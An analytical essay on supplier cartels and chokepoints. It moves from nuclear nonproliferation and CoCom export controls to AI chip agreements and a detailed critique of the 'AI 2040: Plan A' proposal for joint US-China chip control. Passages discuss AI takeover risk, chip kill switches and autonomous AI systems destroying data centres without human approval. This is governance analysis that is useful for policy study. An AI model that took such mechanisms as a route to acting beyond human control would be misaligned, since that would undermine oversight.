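Suppose a dangerous sale would earn the seller $1 billion and add a 1 per cent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $10 billion. A small country that would suffer 2 per cent of the harm expects to lose $200 million from it, so it gains by selling. A superpower that would suffer 30 per cent expects to lose $3 billion, so it does better to refuse. But if another supplier will fill the order, a superpower that refuses faces the same expected harm and also gives up the $1 billion. It has a reason to refuse only if it expects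 the other suppliers to refuse too, and it can be more confident of that with one or two large partners than with twenty small ones.

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while threatening each other with thousands of them. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines two familiar explanations. One is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a grand bargain, which most states accept because it benefits them. The other is that it is a cartel, in which the superpowers force everyone else to go without nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that widespread restraint needed both. Some states would comply only if the superpowers jointly coerced them, but the superpowers could afford to do so only because most states complied willingly. If holding back one determined state costs $10 billion a year, holding back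 thirty costs $300 billion.

They trace the collusion to the superpowers' early experience with allies that built the bomb. France tested one in 1960 and left NATO's military command six years later. China, which the Soviet Union had helped until about 1960, tested one in 1964 and was fighting Soviet troops on their border by 1969. Each superpower could see that an ally with its own bomb was harder to lead. Moscow feared that an American plan to share control of a nuclear fleet with European allies would give West Germany access to the bomb, and Washington gave up the plan in the treaty negotiations. In 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari. American satellites confirmed it, and pressure from both superpowers and several European governments led South Africa to abandon the site.

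Coe and Vaynman also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states stayed out of the treaty or broke it. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found. The data support their claim that the superpowers worked together, but they are weaker evidence of how many states would otherwise have built a bomb.

The collusion also had exceptions. In the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, so it kept sending aid despite strong evidence of a weapons programme. American presidents certified until 1990 that Pakistan did not have a bomb. In September 2026 Russia and China voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council, which suggests that the great powers are now less willing to enforce the rules together.

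### CoCom and the sale of milling machines

Supplier groups also have to restrain their own companies. The United States and its allies founded CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in 1949 to keep weapons, nuclear equipment and advanced industrial goods from the Soviet bloc. No treaty bound its members, who eventually numbered 17. They agreed unanimously on lists of restricted goods, which each government enforced under its own laws. A member that wanted to sell something on the main lists could ask the others for an exception.

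The members disagreed from the start, because Western Europe had more trade with the East to lose than the United States did. Under a 1951 law, the United States threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but the threat mattered less as Europe recovered. During the Korean War the group adopted stricter rules for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain abandoned the extra restrictions in 1957 over American objections, and other members followed. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. He gave up within months, after their governments told them to honour their contracts and pointed out that American farmers were still selling grain to the Soviet Union.

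The most damaging known violation began in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four large milling machines that could shape ship propellers very precisely. The Norwegian state-owned arms maker Kongsberg supplied the computers that guided them. Toshiba Machine's export papers described a simpler model that the rules allowed. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal told CoCom in late 1985, after the machines had reached a Leningrad shipyard, and the public learned of the sale in 1987.

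American officials feared that the machines, which had sold for about $17 million, would help the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers, and that restoring the US Navy's advantage would cost billions of dollars. How much the machines helped is disputed, since Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before they arrived. Congress barred both companies' products from the United States for three years, but no punishment could get the machines back. A Norwegian police inquiry found that companies in France and other member countries had made similar sales in the 1970s, so the group's controls had been failing for longer than anyone had realized.

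A common enemy held CoCom together for more than forty years despite its members' quarrels. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and lets each member decide for itself what to sell. Holders who want to prevent anyone, including themselves, from taking a dangerous step would have no common enemy to unite them.

The countries that supply advanced chips have a looser arrangement. According to Madhani (2023), Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to restrict sales of chipmaking supplies to China, about three months after the United States had acted alone. In December 2025 the United States signed a pact called Pax Silica with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. According to AFP's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* (2025), the pact is meant to secure the members' own supplies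 and make them less dependent on China. Those aims do not require the members to agree on which buyers to refuse. AFP did not list the Netherlands or Taiwan, which control the two narrowest points in chip production, among the signatories.

Washington has also given its partners a reason to doubt its motives. S&P Global (2025) reported that Nvidia and AMD agreed in August 2025 to share revenue from chip sales in China with the US government in exchange for access to that market. This gives the government a financial reason to allow more sales, and allies that gave up sales at its request may want to resume their own.

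### What outsiders get in return

The holders need less coercion if outsiders have something to lose by defecting. The nuclear bargain offers outsiders reactors, fuel and training if they accept inspections. Its value to them depends on whether they trust the supplier. An outsider that sees a one-in-ten chance each year of losing its supply over an unrelated quarrel would expect only about a 35 per cent chance of keeping it for ten years (0.9¹⁰), and might build its own plant. To reduce this fear, the IAEA keeps 90 tonnes of reactor-grade uranium in Kazakhstan for members that are unable, for political reasons, to buy fuel. The reserve could run one large reactor for about three years.

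In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a similar bargain for chips, the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that followed the safety rules of a new International AI Agency. A country that broke the rules would lose access until it complied again. The members would have to follow the rules too.

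Belfield would introduce the agreement in stages. A register of advanced chips could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits and built-in security features would follow, and members would refuse chips to countries outside the agreement only after that. He estimates that the rules would affect fewer than one in 400,000 chips. The suppliers would also be easier to organize than nuclear ones. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many stages of AI chip production have only one to three.

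The nuclear bargain offers outsiders reactor fuel, which is much less dangerous than the bomb material it denies them. The fuel cannot explode, and turning it into bomb material takes further enrichment. But a chip that runs a hospital's AI can also help train a dangerous model. Holders would therefore have to keep watching the chips after selling them, or keep the chips and sell only access to them. Selling computing time would be safer for the holders, but an outsider that relied on it could lose all of it as soon as the holder cut the connection. A reserve of computers in a neutral country, like the uranium reserve in Kazakhstan, might make that dependence easier to accept.

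The United States already makes bargains of this kind without an international agency. Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025) reports that an EU official called adopting American-approved security requirements a key term of the 2025 trade framework. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes chip partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as a possible way to build technical safeguards into the foundations of future AI systems. These partnerships also give American companies new customers and draw the Gulf states away from Chinese technology. A Gulf government could therefore reasonably wonder whether Washington would withhold chips over a safety violation or over a contract with Huawei.

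Belfield discusses three problems with his proposal. It would encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, divide countries into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not, and antagonize China. He replies that existing export controls already encourage smuggling and rival industries, and that his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to chips. That offer has lost value since he wrote, because Beijing now discourages its companies from using American chips at home, and holders cannot secure an outsider's restraint by offering something it has decided to do without.

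### Two holders with different chokepoints

The Secure Chips Agreement would also do little to restrain the main holder. If the United States broke the rules, the other members would struggle to deny chips to the country that designs most of them. A second holder could penalize the main holder if it controlled something else that the main holder needed.

The United States and China are partly in this position, with advanced chips on one side and refined rare earths and magnets on the other. Their 2025 truce suggests that mutual dependence can help in a trade dispute, but it is a weak way to stop a dangerous AI project. If China stopped exporting magnets, American carmakers would face shortages long before the cutoff affected a data centre whose machines were already installed.

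The balance would also be temporary. Suppose the United States needs six years to replace Chinese magnets, and China needs twelve to replace Dutch lithography machines. Each could hurt the other for the first six years, but only the United States could do so for the next six. China might decide to use its leverage before it disappears.

Holders could build a more lasting check into the equipment. From 1958 to 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor nuclear missiles, and launching one required a key from a British officer and a key from an American officer. Chips could similarly be designed to stop working unless both governments regularly sent them permission to continue. Each government could then halt the other's AI projects, even if the other had replaced every import.

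### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the idea of an enforcer on every probe, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, the most detailed proposal for such a system. It describes a future in which the United States and China agree around 2030 to slow the development of superintelligence. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the project, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries do not have to trust each other, because each can check that the other is complying.

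They would first take joint control of new chips, which would go only to licensed customers. They would then use sales records and the power consumption of large data centres to find existing chips and move them to secure sites that both sides could inspect. Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to prepare. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the chips would eventually contain software that let either country halt them at any time. If that software were not ready, the two sides would start with cruder off switches.

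The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, says in an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare.

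The missing 1.5 per cent would still be a lot of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, and 1.5 per cent of that is 30,000. That many could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 100 days, and by 2030 the hidden stock could be much larger. A secret project could therefore train a large model, so the claim that it would need a decade depends on how quickly it could improve its AI with few chips. Plan A would also require AI companies to publish their research, which the secret project could read.

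Phones and personal computers could also supply computing power. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, would take about 5 to 10 per cent of the world's current supply of these devices. Alexander argues that nobody could assemble that many secretly. The largest successful training run spread across many locations has reached only about 0.1 per cent of a frontier model's scale, and it used AI chips. If the world's supply of consumer devices seemed likely to double, Plan A would have governments limit production or require the devices to use chips that can't train AI.

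Falling compute requirements could undermine this estimate sooner than rising production could. If the computation needed for the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, the project would need only 0.02 to 0.04 per cent of today's devices after five years. Alexander acknowledges that no agreement of this kind can work once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI. He thinks cheap measures could delay that point, but not indefinitely.

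Under Plan A, the two governments would therefore raise a shared limit on AI capabilities during the early 2030s, then hold it in the middle of the decade at about the level of the best human experts. AI systems at that level would spend years working out how to make more powerful AI safe. Kokotajlo compares the cooperation this would need with that of the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff coordinated constantly although their governments distrusted each other.

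### Whether either side would carry out the threat

Plan A's penalty for cheating is what the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada, within American reach. Each side's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other side to keep working.

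The idea resembles one from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the world with AI. They think this threat is credible because AI projects are vulnerable. Plan A differs because it would place data centres where the other side could easily attack them.

Forethought thinks the need to act quickly is a serious weakness. Plan A would slow software progress while the world's stock of AI chips kept growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make AI improve itself about five times as fast. If the agreement failed, self-improvement that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 (5² = 25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times as fast). A government that took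 several days to confirm a violation might already have lost.

The country that was cheated might also decide not to respond. Under Plan A, a country is supposed to attack when the other cheats, whereas in ordinary nuclear deterrence fear of retaliation keeps countries from attacking. If the United States cheated and China bombed its data centres, the United States would bomb China's, so fear of retaliation could protect the cheater. China would also be worse off in the race that followed. In Forethought's figures for 2040, China would have 20 per cent of the world's computing power and the United States 35 per cent. After both sides had destroyed the exposed data centres, only chips in storage would remain, with 8 per cent of them in China and 80 per cent in the United States. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy each other's chip plants and robot factories,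 and with them much of both economies.

Exposed data centres could also tempt a country to strike first. A government planning to cheat could prepare to destroy its rival's data centres as soon as the rival noticed the cheating. A government that only suspected a secret project might start its own to avoid being too late. Kokotajlo defends exposed data centres on the grounds that destroying them would return both sides to roughly where they stood before the agreement, so breaking it would not start a faster race. This reduces the reward for cheating only if the victim is willing and able to respond.

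Forethought suggests that very reliable AI systems could destroy the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable and mistakes much worse. If two countries each had a system with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm every year, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰). Withholding the messages that keep chips running would be a better first response, because the chips could start again once inspectors had found the error. But a determined cheater might have disabled that mechanism.

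As an alternative, Forethought proposes stopping construction of data centres and chip plants while letting AI improve slowly through better software. Each country would then have less computing power to misuse if the agreement collapsed. But software is easier to steal than hardware, so secret projects would benefit more. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer but would start by limiting hardware, because governments can add data centres later much more easily than they can persuade owners to destroy them.

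### Third countries and concentrated power

Canada and Mongolia have reason to object. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one critic doubts that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centres placed there because the United States could easily destroy them. Mowshowitz replies that getting them to accept would not be especially difficult if Canada earned enough from the arrangement. Payment might win over a government, but it would not protect the people living near the data centres. The arrangement becomes harder still if a third power catches up. Forethought points out that if only China could strike some European data centres, the United States would have to rely on its rival to punish European cheating.

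Other countries would receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates, but hardly any say in the rules. Alexander calls these benefits a nice gesture that is not strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI. He also calls the chip-making countries client states on short leashes. That underestimates the Netherlands and Taiwan, each of which could hold up production of advanced chips. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the agreement would eventually include every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Those countries could demand a vote in return for cooperating.

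Critics also fear that the controls would help governments dominate their own citizens. Alexander answers that the rules would resemble American rules for addictive medicines, which require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections but don't put ordinary people under surveillance. Plan A would ban companies from training new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but require them to publish their methods. The project expects that about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035. Kokotajlo argues that without an agreement, a president or company with a superintelligence could end democracy in the United States.

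Alexander is less confident than the project that power would remain spread out. A government could ban open-weight models and never require companies to publish their research. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) identifies a related gap in Plan A. The plan explains in detail how each side could see and destroy the other's computers, but not how the two would jointly decide when to raise the capability limit, what counted as a violation and how to treat a new member. Forethought also worries that Plan A would help China catch up in chips and software, and so make a Chinese victory more likely if the agreement failed. It still considers this a smaller danger than AI taking over, which the plan makes less likely.

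The AI Futures Project puts the chance that governments will adopt something like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo estimates that even if they did, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15 per cent.

Official talks have been far more modest. American and Chinese diplomats held their first government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios and Reuters reported. The two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November. Such a channel might help them explain a suspicious event sooner, but it gives neither country any control over the other's chips.

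### Whether a lasting cartel is a world government

Two governments that can each halt the other's projects are not a singleton in Bostrom's sense, because neither has the final say. Outsiders may see little difference, since vetoes held by the United States and China would not protect Brazil from something both agreed to do.

In *Bounding Power* (2007), Daniel Deudney describes "negarchy", an alternative to both anarchy and rule from above in which the members restrain each other so that none can rule the rest. His main example is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War. The states gave up some powers to a common government but kept their own militias, partly to prevent that government from dominating them. Deudney thinks nuclear weapons require similar mutual restraints between countries. A group of holders could follow this model if outsiders had representatives in it and some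 means of resisting its decisions. But the Civil War shows that such a union can break down violently over a disagreement its members cannot settle.

The political theorist Pavel Dufek argued in 2019 that defending Earth against asteroids would eventually require a world state. He doubted that a loose network of governments could make and enforce decisions of that size, or that an authority strong enough to do so would remain democratic. His argument applies less directly to holders of a chokepoint, because deflecting an asteroid requires command of rockets, money and perhaps nuclear weapons, while holders can often achieve their aim by declining to sell. They resemble his world state more when they bomb a secret factory or punish one of their own members.

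Two governments could run a ten-year agreement through regular negotiation, but over a century they would have to admit new powers, replace failed members and settle disputes about rules their founders never imagined. The institutions that did this would look increasingly like a government. Alexander notes that the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. He thinks an AI agreement would probably collapse if the two sides did nothing with it for fifty years, so he wants them to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

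Plan A deals with this by replacing the agreement, which began with two countries checking each other's chips. Around 2040, once researchers were very confident that AI systems were safe, governments would give them final authority over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. People would continue to decide ordinary policy. Alexander argues that trustworthy AI could prevent wars and coups that human leaders might start. But an authority that no government could overrule on war would have much of the power of a singleton.

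The choice of input also affects how much power a cartel has. A country that could not buy advanced chips could still feed its people, run its courts and choose its leaders. A cartel that controlled the only general-purpose fabricators could decide what every other country was able to build, without passing any laws.
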